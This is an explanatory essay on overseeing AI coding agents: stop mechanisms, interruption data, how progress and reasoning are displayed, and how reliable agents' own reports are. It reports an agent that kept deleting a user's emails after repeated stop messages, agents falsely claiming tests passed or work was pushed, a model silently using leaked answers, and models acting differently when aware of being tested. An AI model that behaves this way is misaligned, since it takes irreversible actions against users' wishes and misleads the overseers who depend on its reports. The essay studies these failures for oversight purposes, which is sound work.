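Yue tried to stop the agent by messaging it from a phone. In the screenshot Willison describes, Yue asked at 6:00 pm what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to delete more. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue ran to the computer, and the deletions ended only when Yue killed all the processes on it. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that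 hundreds of emails were lost. All these accounts are based on Yue's own posts.

The screenshot doesn't show whether the model had received Yue's messages, though reports generally describe the agent as ignoring them. The harness may have been holding them until the run ended. In that case the fix would be different, because better training would not help a model respond to messages it hadn't received.

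OpenClaw did have a stop that bypassed the model. A code change made soon after the incident, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows which messages triggered it before. A message consisting only of `/stop` ended the run, cleared the queue and stopped any subagents. The single words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt" also ended the run. The whole message had to match, and none of Yue's did. If Yue's copy used this list, sending "stop" alone would have worked where "Stop don't do anything" did not.

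The change added 14 phrases, two of which match Yue's last two messages, and made the harness ignore trailing punctuation. "Do not do that" still wasn't recognized, but the next beta version added it, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026).

A longer list of stop phrases helps, but people in a hurry will still use wordings that aren't on it. The harness can't react to every message containing "stop", because "stop the old server before you run the tests" is an ordinary instruction. A button or dedicated key avoids the problem. OpenClaw's browser interface already had a Stop button, but it was no use to someone using a chat app on a phone.

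OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also documents a setting that makes any new message, whatever its wording, end the current run and start a new one. By default, a new message instead steers the active run the next time the harness calls the model. The documented way to end a background process is to ask the agent to kill it, so that step still depends on the model.

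### What developers ask of a model told to stop

Researchers studied how agents respond to interruption long before coding agents existed. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looked at reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In one example, a robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it loses the reward. The robot may then learn to stay indoors even in good weather, which nobody intended.

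"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it learns. In the long run, the agent should act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it, so it learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. The paper shows that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property under certain conditions, and that a similar method called Sarsa has it after a small change.

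The definition covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. A safely interruptible agent could still leave a migration half finished or fail to apply a correction. Coding models don't normally learn during a session, so the idea is more relevant to their training. For example, if a developer scored every interrupted task as a failure, training could favour behaviour that makes interruptions less likely.

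Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct that should guide its model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and ranks human control above finishing a task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and was still asking for feedback (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

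OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an evolving document of background values and explicit rules. Under versions from late 2025, models should not pursue evading shutdown as a goal. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct it or shut it down, although it may express disagreement.

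These documents describe the behaviour developers want, which training may not achieve. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that training models is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. A user who types "please stop" into a chat may have to rely on the model's training, while pressing Esc doesn't depend on it.

### How often people interrupt

The most detailed field data come from Anthropic's February study, which used records of interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. The database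 job, at more than an hour, would have been an extreme case.

The growth was steady across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that it came partly from users increasingly trusting the tool with larger tasks, and not only from better models.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

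That is plausible, but other explanations would produce the same numbers. New users can refuse an action they dislike at the permission prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, as the study acknowledges. The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may therefore be between heavy users and everyone else, rather than an effect of experience.

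Claude also classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for 500,000 turns in which the agent stopped by itself. The most common were:

| Why users interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
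| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

If new and experienced users interrupted for the same reasons, between 1.6% and 2.9% of turns included an interruption to provide context or a correction. That category includes both catching a mistake and adding a detail the user had forgotten to mention, so users probably caught errors in a smaller share of turns. The 17% for slow or excessive work is also hard to interpret, because some of those commands had presumably hung, while others may have been slow test suites that would have finished.

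It matters that an agent can stop on its own to ask a question, because this works even when nobody is watching. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments. In the database job, the agent would have had no reason to ask about the configuration file, because its output showed no sign of uncertainty about the choice.

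The study covers only one company's products. Claude produced the labels, and privacy restrictions prevented the researchers from checking them against the underlying conversations. An interruption also shows only that a user stepped in, not that the user was right or that the agent applied the correction.

The study was also done before auto mode became the default. Beginners' agents now start with the independence that experienced users previously chose to give theirs, and the February data can't show whether beginners interrupt more to compensate.

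Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analysed Claude Code data from companies in spring 2026 and found a 99.9th percentile run length of 94 minutes. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, counts idle time differently from Anthropic, so some of the increase from Anthropic's 45 minutes may come from that difference. One long run in the Jellyfish data lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for automated builds and tests to finish.

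Jellyfish Research also found that a person was actively involved for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Someone may still have been watching without typing, and the data don't distinguish an interruption from a message that adds context.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. Users usually leave the choice of configuration file to the agent.

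The same study found that sessions that ran into trouble recovered more often when the user knew the subject. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task from the conversation. Among sessions with clear signs of failure, such as errors or failed tests, 15% of those with expert users still ended in success backed by firm evidence, compared with 4% of those with novices. Anthropic suggests that expertise is valuable partly because it helps users steer the agent. But the database job passes its tests, so even an expert would need some other reason to check which file the agent had opened.

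## What the user sees: logs, live output and summaries

In the database job, the tests pass and the agent never asks about the configuration file. Unless the user already suspects a problem, they will catch the mistake only if something on the screen looks wrong. How visible the work is depends on the answers to four questions:

- What does the tool record?
- Who writes the record: the harness, the running command or the model?
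- When can the user see it?
- How much do they have to read?

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool for supervising several coding agents at once. The tool keeps three records of each session. Ordinary software copies the raw events into a log, then a small language model writes a medium-length history and a one-line update for the screen. If the model makes a mistake, the mistake appears in the two records people are most likely to read, and they would have to open the raw log to discover it.

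### Seven kinds of display

| Display | What it contains | Who writes it | When it appears | How much reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool log | Every tool call and its result, including the text of files | The harness | During the turn and afterwards | Hours, for a long turn |
| Structured event stream | The same events as labelled records with times | The harness | As each event happens | Little, if a program filters it first |
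| Live command output | Whatever the running command prints | The command | While the command runs | From one line to thousands |
| Heartbeat or elapsed time | A sign that something is still running | The harness | Continuously | A glance |
| Percentage done | The finished share of a known amount of work | The command or the harness | Continuously | A glance |
| Collapsed summary line | A count of actions, such as "Read 3 files" | The harness | After each group of actions | A glance |
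| Displayed reasoning | Text the model produces before it acts, or a summary of that text | The model, or a second model that summarises it | Usually before the action | Often several paragraphs |

Claude Code and Codex already save most of what an event stream needs. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used the two tools in their daily work. Both tools record the same six kinds of event, each with a timestamp: session details, user messages, reasoning, text for the user, tool calls and tool results. A short script could read such a log and print the name of each configuration file the agent opens. For the database job, it would print a single line.

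Live command output comes straight from the running program, so the model can't misdescribe it. The output can still arrive late, because many programs print line by line to a terminal but in batches to a pipe. A test runner that does this can look frozen for minutes.

An elapsed-time counter doesn't show whether a command is making progress, because the harness can keep counting either way. Codex's counter, for example, reached "Working 60s" while Codex waited for a web server that was never going to exit. The time since the command last printed something would be more informative and take up no more space.

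### The same ten minutes in three displays

Suppose the agent spends the first seven minutes of the database job searching for the settings, then reading and editing 30 files. The migration takes the next three. The leftover configuration file is `config/database.yml`, and the live one is `app/settings.toml`. A tool log might look like this, without the text of the files and with most of the middle cut:

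```
00:04  search  "database"            2 files: config/database.yml

app/settings.toml
00:11  read    config/database.yml   38 lines
00:19  read    app/customers.py      212 lines
  ...          28 more reads
03:02  edit    config/database.yml   +4 -3
03:10  edit    app/customers.py      +11 -9
  ...          28 more edits
07:00  run     migrate --env development
10:00  exit 0
```

A display that collapses everything would reduce this to four lines:

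```
Searched for 1 pattern
Read 30 files
Edited 30 files
Ran 1 command (3m 0s)
```

Displayed reasoning would be much longer, but the important part might be near the start:

```
The connection settings are in config/database.yml. Update
the driver there first, then replace the old library's calls
in each module that uses them.
```

The log contains everything the user needs, but they have to notice that the search found two files and the agent opened only one. The collapsed version contains no file names, so nobody could find the mistake in it. The wrong assumption appears explicitly only in the reasoning, where a user could disagree with it. But the model might not write the assumption down, and a user who didn't know the project would probably accept it.

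An elapsed-time display would show "10m 00s" and nothing else.

### When a percentage makes sense

A progress display needs a total to show a percentage. For a test suite, the test runner can get one by counting the tests before it starts. If the suite has 600 tests and 240 have finished, the display can show 40%. Some tests are slower than others, so that may not be 40% of the suite's 12-minute running time, but after the first run the harness could also use that run's duration to estimate progress.

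*The importance of percent-done progress indicators for computer-human interfaces* (1985), by Brad Myers, reported an experiment in which people preferred to have progress indicators. *Rethinking the Progress Bar* (2007), by Chris Harrison and colleagues, found that the way a bar moves changes how long a wait seems, and that people particularly dislike pauses near the end. Both studies were about the experience of waiting, and a more pleasant wait doesn't make users more likely to notice that an agent is editing the wrong file.

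Jakob Nielsen's textbook *Usability Engineering* (1993) recommended showing the percentage of work done for waits of more than about ten seconds. When the total amount of work is unknown, Nielsen suggested showing how much the program has done so far. For example, a search through an unknown number of databases could print the name of each database as the search reaches it.

An agent's repair work is open-ended in the same way. If the harness divided the database job into editing, migrating and testing, the progress bar would reach 100% at minute 22, when the first test run ended with failures. The agent would still have three cycles and at least 45 minutes left.

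Earlier jobs are also a poor guide to how long a new one will take in total. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median request took 38 seconds, but one in a hundred took about 44 minutes or more. The 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute made up 85% of all the time spent on tool calls. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the type of tool isn't enough to predict how long a call will take, and suggest also looking at what the call does and how long recent calls took. That would work well for estimating the length of a repeated test run, but it wouldn't predict how many times the agent will need to run the tests.

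The model could estimate what percentage of the job is done, but the user couldn't check the estimate until the job was over. A status line such as "second attempt, migration finished, tests running" is safer because the harness can fill in most of it from the tool calls.

A percentage also measures only how much of the work is finished. During the fourth test run, the bar would reach 100% even though the application was still configured to start with the old settings.

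### Running, stopped or waiting

Users can lose track of even an agent's basic state. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people at a large technology company to design an agent for a coffee chain's website and then watch it run. The participants paid close attention, but seven of them still lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for input.

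The problem was worse for participants who chose to hide what the agent was doing. One turned off the markers that showed where the agent was about to click, and didn't notice it adding four croissants to the cart. Another displayed only the names of actions, such as clicks. When this participant asked for drinks with oat milk, the agent went through the menu one category at a time, and the participant couldn't tell from the action names whether this was a sensible strategy or a malfunction.

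Showing more detail also caused problems. One participant who set the agent to describe each action as fully as possible found that this produced "way too much text", and ended up ignoring the chat and watching only the web page. Seven participants paused the agent to catch up.

The study was small, with short sessions on a single website, and the participants had only just built their agents, so the proportion may be quite different among people who use a coding tool every day. But users of a coding tool also have more to keep track of, because the agent, its background commands and its subagents can each run or stop independently.

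A status line would have helped these participants, provided it was correct. In *[Bug] Antigravity gets stuck on "Waiting for user input" during file search*, a user of Google's coding tool reports that the chat displayed a message about waiting for input, but there was no question to answer or button to press. Typing "continue" got the agent moving again, but pressing the tool's own Continue button only made it repeat the failed search.

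### Output speed and reading speed

Agents produce text faster than people can read it, by a factor of six to nine if published figures are taken at face value. Zhu and colleagues measured a median output speed of 46.8 tokens per second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Long and colleagues compare these speeds with about 5.3 tokens per second for an average adult reader. That figure is converted from an estimate of 238 words per minute for adults silently reading English non-fiction.

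That overstates how far a user would fall behind when reading only the model's own text. Zhu and colleagues calculated the speed of a step by dividing the number of tokens the model produced by the time between its last input and its last output. The token count includes the text of tool calls, as well as reasoning that the user may never see, which made up 41% of Codex's output. The time excludes waiting for commands to finish. Averaged over all the time the agents spent on requests, the output in these logs was about 19 tokens per second. If hidden reasoning makes up the same share in both tools, the rest comes to about 11 tokens per second, still twice as fast as an average person reads.

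The headline figures leave out the results of tool calls, so the gap between reading time and the model's working time is much wider for a user who wants to read the full tool log. The median step added 875 tokens to the context, mostly tool results, user messages or the model's own previous output. Reading those tokens would take 2 minutes and 45 seconds, while the model typically spent about five seconds on a step.

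If the 30 files in the database job average 1,500 tokens each, a person reading at an average speed would need about 2 hours and 20 minutes to read what the agent reads in the first three minutes. The model's own output also takes time to read. Long and colleagues cite Anthropic's June study of expertise, in which a typical request led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words written by the model. Reading those words would take about 13 minutes.

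Hardly anyone would read a log from beginning to end. A programmer who knows the project can skim a list of file names and stop at one that looks out of place. The speed figures are therefore a good reason to shorten the display, but they don't determine what to leave out. File names take little time to read. If each of the 30 names is ten tokens long, reading them all takes about a minute, and skimming them takes a few seconds.

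### "Read 3 files"

Until early 2026, Claude Code listed the files it was reading and the patterns it was searching for. From version 2.1.20, Anthropic collapsed these details into lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". WXLCKNO's *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* (2026), posted on the programmers' forum Hacker News on February 11, drew 393 comments. Sawers's *Claude Code hid file-access data* (2026) reports that by February 18 a new open-source tool had appeared for people who wanted to see what the agent was doing.

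Many of the commenters used the file names to catch the agent starting in the wrong place. One, the chief technology officer of a company with a large codebase, said that a file with "payment" in its name may belong to a different part of the business from the one the task is about. They saw agents make this mistake at least once a day. They wanted to see what Claude was reading in the first three seconds, before switching to another session. Nearly the same check would have caught the mistake in the database job.

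Another user had often interrupted after seeing the file names, to give Claude a little more context, and estimated that this saved thousands of tokens each time. Others wanted to look back over a session. Someone wrote a patch that restores the names. According to its description, *show file in collapsed read*, Claude Code already had them. It displayed them briefly while the agent was reading, then discarded them when the line collapsed, which made the history harder to skim. Reading a file often takes a fraction of a second, so a user would have to be looking at that moment to see the name.

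Several people asked what a count was for. If the display shows only that Claude has read four files, the user can't tell whether they were the right four. One commenter thought Claude Code might as well show a spinner.

Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, defended the change in the same discussion, posting as bcherny. He wrote that when Claude Code first came out, the model could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went off course. Now it often ran for minutes or hours, sometimes for days, and made far more tool calls. Users complained of being overwhelmed by the output, and terminals have little room and can be slow to draw. The team therefore wanted to show the most relevant information, such as file edits, and let people open the rest when they needed it. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for more than a month before its release. Cherny reported that most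 users preferred it, but gave no figures, and accepted that it had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

Cherny is right that a display designed for 30-second runs won't work for a run of several hours. This is mainly a reason to hide file contents and long command output, and a weaker reason to hide file names, at least in the first few minutes, when the list is still short and a wrong choice of file is easiest to correct.

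The team first suggested that people who wanted the names turn on verbose mode, which at that time also displayed the model's reasoning and the full transcripts of subagents. A blind programmer, replying to Boris Cherny, explained that this didn't help because a screen reader reads every line aloud in order, while sighted people can skip text they don't need. The old display had given this user about the right amount of information, but the new default gave "no information" and verbose mode gave "all information".

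Anthropic then reduced what verbose mode shows. It now lists file paths, and users press Ctrl+O to see reasoning and subagent output. This gave most of the people who had complained what they had asked for, but many of them kept objecting to the old version because the name hadn't changed. Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed it.

The collapsed line seems to have remained the default. According to the patch's description, Claude Code still displays "Read 3 files" without the patch, and 184 people had reacted to the original complaint on GitHub. The description is undated, so the newest versions may differ.

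For the database job, the effect depends on whether the display still names the files the agent edits. If it does, the user would see `config/database.yml` at minute 3 instead of in the first few seconds, which is a small loss. The loss would be greater if the agent had only read the leftover file and copied its settings into another one, because the wrong name might never have stayed on the screen long enough to read.

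### The dispute over hidden reasoning

In the same months, Anthropic also stopped displaying the model's reasoning by default. This became a point of dispute in April, when a user published an analysis of stored Claude Code sessions and argued that the model had begun to think much less. Claude had written the analysis, which estimated a drop of about 67% by late February.

Cherny, again posting as bcherny, answered that the change affected only the display and that the model was reasoning as before. Anthropic had hidden the text because most people didn't look at it. The hidden text was a summary, and Claude Code responded faster when it didn't have to wait for one. Anyone who wanted the summaries back could turn on the `showThinkingSummaries` setting.

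Cherny also described two changes that did affect how much the model thinks. From February 9, the newest model set its own reasoning length. On March 3, Anthropic lowered the default effort level to medium and told users in a dialog. So the user may have been right that something had changed, even though the missing text was not good evidence of it.

The analysis went wrong partly because the display setting also affected what was recorded. With the summaries off, Claude Code stopped saving readable reasoning in the session files, so anyone who studied those files later would find it missing. Collapsing file names doesn't cause this problem, because the names remain in the log.

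Around the same time, a real bug affected how reasoning was handled. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug caused reasoning to be cleared at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). Displaying the reasoning might not have helped users diagnose this, because they would have seen new reasoning appear as usual, with no sign that the model was no longer receiving the old reasoning.

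Commenters described several uses for the text. Some stopped Claude when it was reasoning in the wrong direction. One read it mostly after a failure, to work out what to change before trying again, and another often noticed from it that their request had left something out. Another user ran scripts that monitored the reasoning of unsupervised agents and interrupted them whenever the word "pragmatic" appeared, because in this user's experience it meant that Claude was about to take a shortcut. Such a script can keep up with the output, but it works only if the text is available.

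Others doubted that the displayed reasoning was a reliable guide. One had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing. Anthropic's own research has found that displayed reasoning often leaves out things that influenced the answer. Several people also suspected that Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from training their models on the reasoning, a motive Cherny didn't mention in his explanation.

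The complaints continued into May. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) describes a Bloomberg report on workshops that Anthropic's customers attended in London. Some developers there felt pushed out of programming as they watched Claude Code produce code for hours or days, and they pointed out that recent versions no longer displayed the reasoning. Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, told Bloomberg that the system was "incredibly secure".

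A user who turned the summaries back on for the database job might see the sentence about `config/database.yml`. But Claude Code would still show a shortened version of the reasoning, and a summary of several minutes' work could easily mention the new database library and leave out which file held the settings.

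## How far an agent's own report can be trusted

When the database job ends, the last thing on the screen is a message from the agent. It might read:

```
The application now uses the new database settings. I updated
30 files, migrated the development database and ran the full
test suite. All tests pass.
```

Only the first sentence is false. The agent did edit 30 files, the migration did run, and the tests do pass. But these true sentences make the false one easier to believe, and a user who has been away for an hour will probably read this message first and may read nothing else.

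### Plan, log and self-report

A session can leave three records of the same work:

- The stated plan is the agent's description of what it is going to do. It may be a sentence such as "I'll find the settings, update the code and run the tests", or entries in a task list that the harness provides.
- The tool log lists the tool calls and their results.
- The self-report is the agent's own written account of what it did, usually its final message.

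The model writes the plan and the self-report, while the harness writes the log. The model influences what the log contains by choosing the commands, but it can't add an entry for a test run that never happened, as long as the log file is somewhere the agent can't edit. The log is therefore a good but limited check on the plan and the self-report. For example, it shows that the test suite exited with code 0, but not that the tests loaded the right configuration file.

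### How much of the log reaches the report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compared these records across 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from a public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Open-source developers contribute by installing a tool that records their agent sessions and links them to the code they commit. The collection has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. Its contributors are early adopters willing to publish their work, and 83% of the study's sessions used Claude Code.

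The comparison worked like this:

1. Software sorted every tool call into one of six types: reading, writing, running a command, using the network, organising work (task lists and subagents), and other.
2. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the agent's prose into planned steps and claims about finished work. Keyword rules then sorted these into the same six types.
3. The researchers matched each claim to at most one log entry. A simple rule handled claims that named a file or command, and the language model judged most of the rest.

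Omission is the share of log entries that no claim in the agent's report matches. It averaged 0.906, so reports covered about one action in eleven on average. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the report and had it list the actions the report implied. They scored the list against the log with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the list contains wrong actions or leaves out real ones. The mean was 0.20 and the median was 0.14.

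Both results mostly reflect how short the reports are. Because a claim can match only one log entry, a report with four claims can refer to at most four of 59 actions, so omission is at least 0.93. The median was 0.95. "I updated 30 files" counts as a reference to one edit, although a reader would take it to cover all 30. Even an accurate list of four actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59. The one-in-eleven figure is correct under the study's definition, but it does not show that agents keep ten-elevenths of their work from users.

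### Why omission is not deception

A good summary has to leave out most actions, such as the 28 routine file reads, or it would be about as long as the list of tool calls. But it does need to tell the user that a search found two possible configuration files and the agent opened only one. A measure that counts omissions treats all these entries alike, so a report could improve its score by listing a few routine reads and still leave out the search.

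Deception involves leading someone to believe something false. A report of any length can do this, and its omission score doesn't show whether it does. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher, after allowing for the length of the session and the report. That difference is too small to serve as a warning sign, though it doesn't quite match the paper's abstract, which describes omission as unrelated to later correction.

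Some omissions matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test in which the solution to a coding task was already somewhere in the project, such as in a newer copy of a package or in an earlier change that someone had reversed. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70% of the time. Every sentence in such a report could be true, but a user who knew that the agent had copied its fix from a reversed change would probably want to find out why it was reversed.

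### When the report resembles the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the work the agent planned or the work it did. They compared sequences of steps using the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, even if other steps come in between. For example, the LCS of "read, write, run" and "read, run, write" has two steps, because "write" and "run" are in a different order.

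If P is the plan, L the log and R the report, and |P| is the number of steps in the plan, then:

- divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|
- repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 when the log contains the whole plan in order and 1 when it contains none of it. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log, and negative when it fits the log better.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in how an application handles dates. The agent plans to read the code, change it and run the tests, then reports having done all three.

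| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, run |
| Log | read, read, run, write, write, read, write, write |
| Report | read, write, run |

The log's only "run" comes before all its "write" entries, so the longest series it shares with the plan has two steps, either "read, write" or "read, run". Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. The report's three claims each match an entry in the log, which leaves five of the eight entries unmatched, so omission is 5/8. The report is identical to the plan but shares only two steps in order with the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3, or 1/3.

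In this case, the agent ran the tests once to reproduce the bug, then edited the code four times and never tested the result. Each claim in "I read the code, fixed the bug and ran the tests" is true separately, since the agent did read, write and run something, but anyone reading the sentence would assume that the tests came last.

Across the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, the median repair was exactly zero, and repair was positive in 39% of sessions. Reports in general did not resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose with divergence, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports were closer to the log when agents followed their plans, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed the result.

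Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, it also contains every part of the plan that appears in the report, so repair can't be positive. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence × |P| / |R|, a limit that rises as the agent departs from its plan. In the date example, repair equals this limit, which is 1/3.

The ceiling doesn't force repair upwards, though. Reports could have stayed close to the log even when the plan failed, and often they didn't. Another possible cause is that the same keyword rules sorted the plans and the reports, while different rules sorted the log. A phrase that those rules misclassified would be misclassified in both texts, making them look more alike. The paper doesn't compare each report with the plan from an unrelated session, which would help show how much of the effect comes from the method. The drift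 is plausible because the plan is often still in the model's context when it writes the report, but the size of the drift is uncertain.

Departing from a plan isn't a bad sign in itself. Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average, and developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when a session diverged more from its plan. An agent that reads the code and finds its plan was wrong should change course and say in its report that it did.

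### A count of false claims that failed its check

The September study doesn't give the share of claims that are false, which would be the most useful number. Its language model marked 35% of claims as unsupported by the log. To check these judgements, the researchers had a person who hadn't seen the model's answers decide whether any action in the log supported each of 99 claims the model had judged.

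The model had judged 66 of the 99 claims to be supported, and the person judged 36 to be supported. They agreed on only 55 claims. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the person rejected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the 35% figure.

The person's answers can't replace it, because the sample left out claims that simple rules could match and was deliberately chosen to include a mix of the model's verdicts. A claim can also be true even if the log doesn't support it. For example, a subagent might have run the tests, or the user might have run them in another window.

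Some of the rejected claims are still hard to excuse. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but its commands had only searched the test files. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed changes to a shared repository, but the log contained only commands that display changes. In both cases, the agent reported an outcome without taking the action that would normally produce it. About a third of all the claims in the study were about outcomes, which are usually the claims users care about most.

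The failed check is also a reason for caution about having a second model review an agent's reports. The judge in this study came from the same model family as most of the agents, which may have made it more lenient. Anthropic found a small effect of this kind in Mythos 5.1, which graded transcripts of bad behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had produced them. That effect is far too small to explain the gap between 66 and 36, so most of the leniency probably has another cause.

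### False reports that developers noticed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used developers' complaints to study the problem. They collected 20,574 sessions, of which 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so their data overlap with the September study's. A language model searched each session for breakdowns that led the developer to correct the agent or push back. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine, a much better result than the September study's judge achieved. The task was probably easier because the text included the developer's complaint.

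Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 23% of these breakdowns, or about 3,600 cases. Usually the agent had claimed success or completion too early. In one session, a developer asked the agent to verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the whole chain was complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error, because the database had no column called `extra_ips`.

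That 23% is a share of known breakdowns, not of all reports or sessions. The method also can't detect false reports that the developer believed, which are the most dangerous. In the database job, there would be no complaint to count until the user started the application and noticed the old settings.

Developers may be less likely to notice problems when they leave most of the coding to the agent. In 41% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed. Developers kept 65% of the lines the agent produced in those sessions, compared with 56% when they shared the coding with the agent. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean the code was better or that developers checked it less.

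Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. That growth was not statistically significant when code-editor and command-line sessions were analyzed separately. Inaccurate reports were involved in 27% of command-line breakdowns and 20% of editor breakdowns. Command-line sessions also made up more of the later data, so this shift could explain some of the increase.

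The study also found that when a breakdown was visibly resolved, the developer had to push back first in 91% of cases. This figure is less striking than it sounds because the study counted a breakdown only if the developer had objected to something. Cases where an agent corrected its own report before anyone complained would normally be missing from the data.

### What the model developers measure

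Anthropic and OpenAI both test for false reports before they release a model, and both found improvements in 2026.

Anthropic searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training tasks, its classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6. The classifier is designed to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. It might well miss a report like the one in the date example, which makes three true claims in a misleading order.

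Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions in which another model probed Mythos 5.1 for bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but it may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 35% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. The figure rose to 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes the results, or in which direction.

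OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of false statements in final coding messages, including invented actions, checks that never happened and background work that wasn't running. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the models a task that needed web search and made the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol's final message left out the fact that search was unavailable ten times as often as Astra's did.

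OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to produce dishonest answers, and it left out the standard instructions that discourage such answers in its products. The ratios are good evidence that Astra is more honest than its predecessor under those conditions, but they can't be used to work out how often it is dishonest in ordinary work. The user of the database job can't tell from either company's figures how likely it is that the message on the screen is wrong.

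### Linking each claim to the log

A harness can make a report easier to check by attaching evidence to it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention several research tools from 2026 that do this. LEDGER builds a graph linking an agent's claims to evidence in its session, and HANSEL extracts evidence from the histories of web agents. TRACER records which tool result supports a claim as the model writes that claim.

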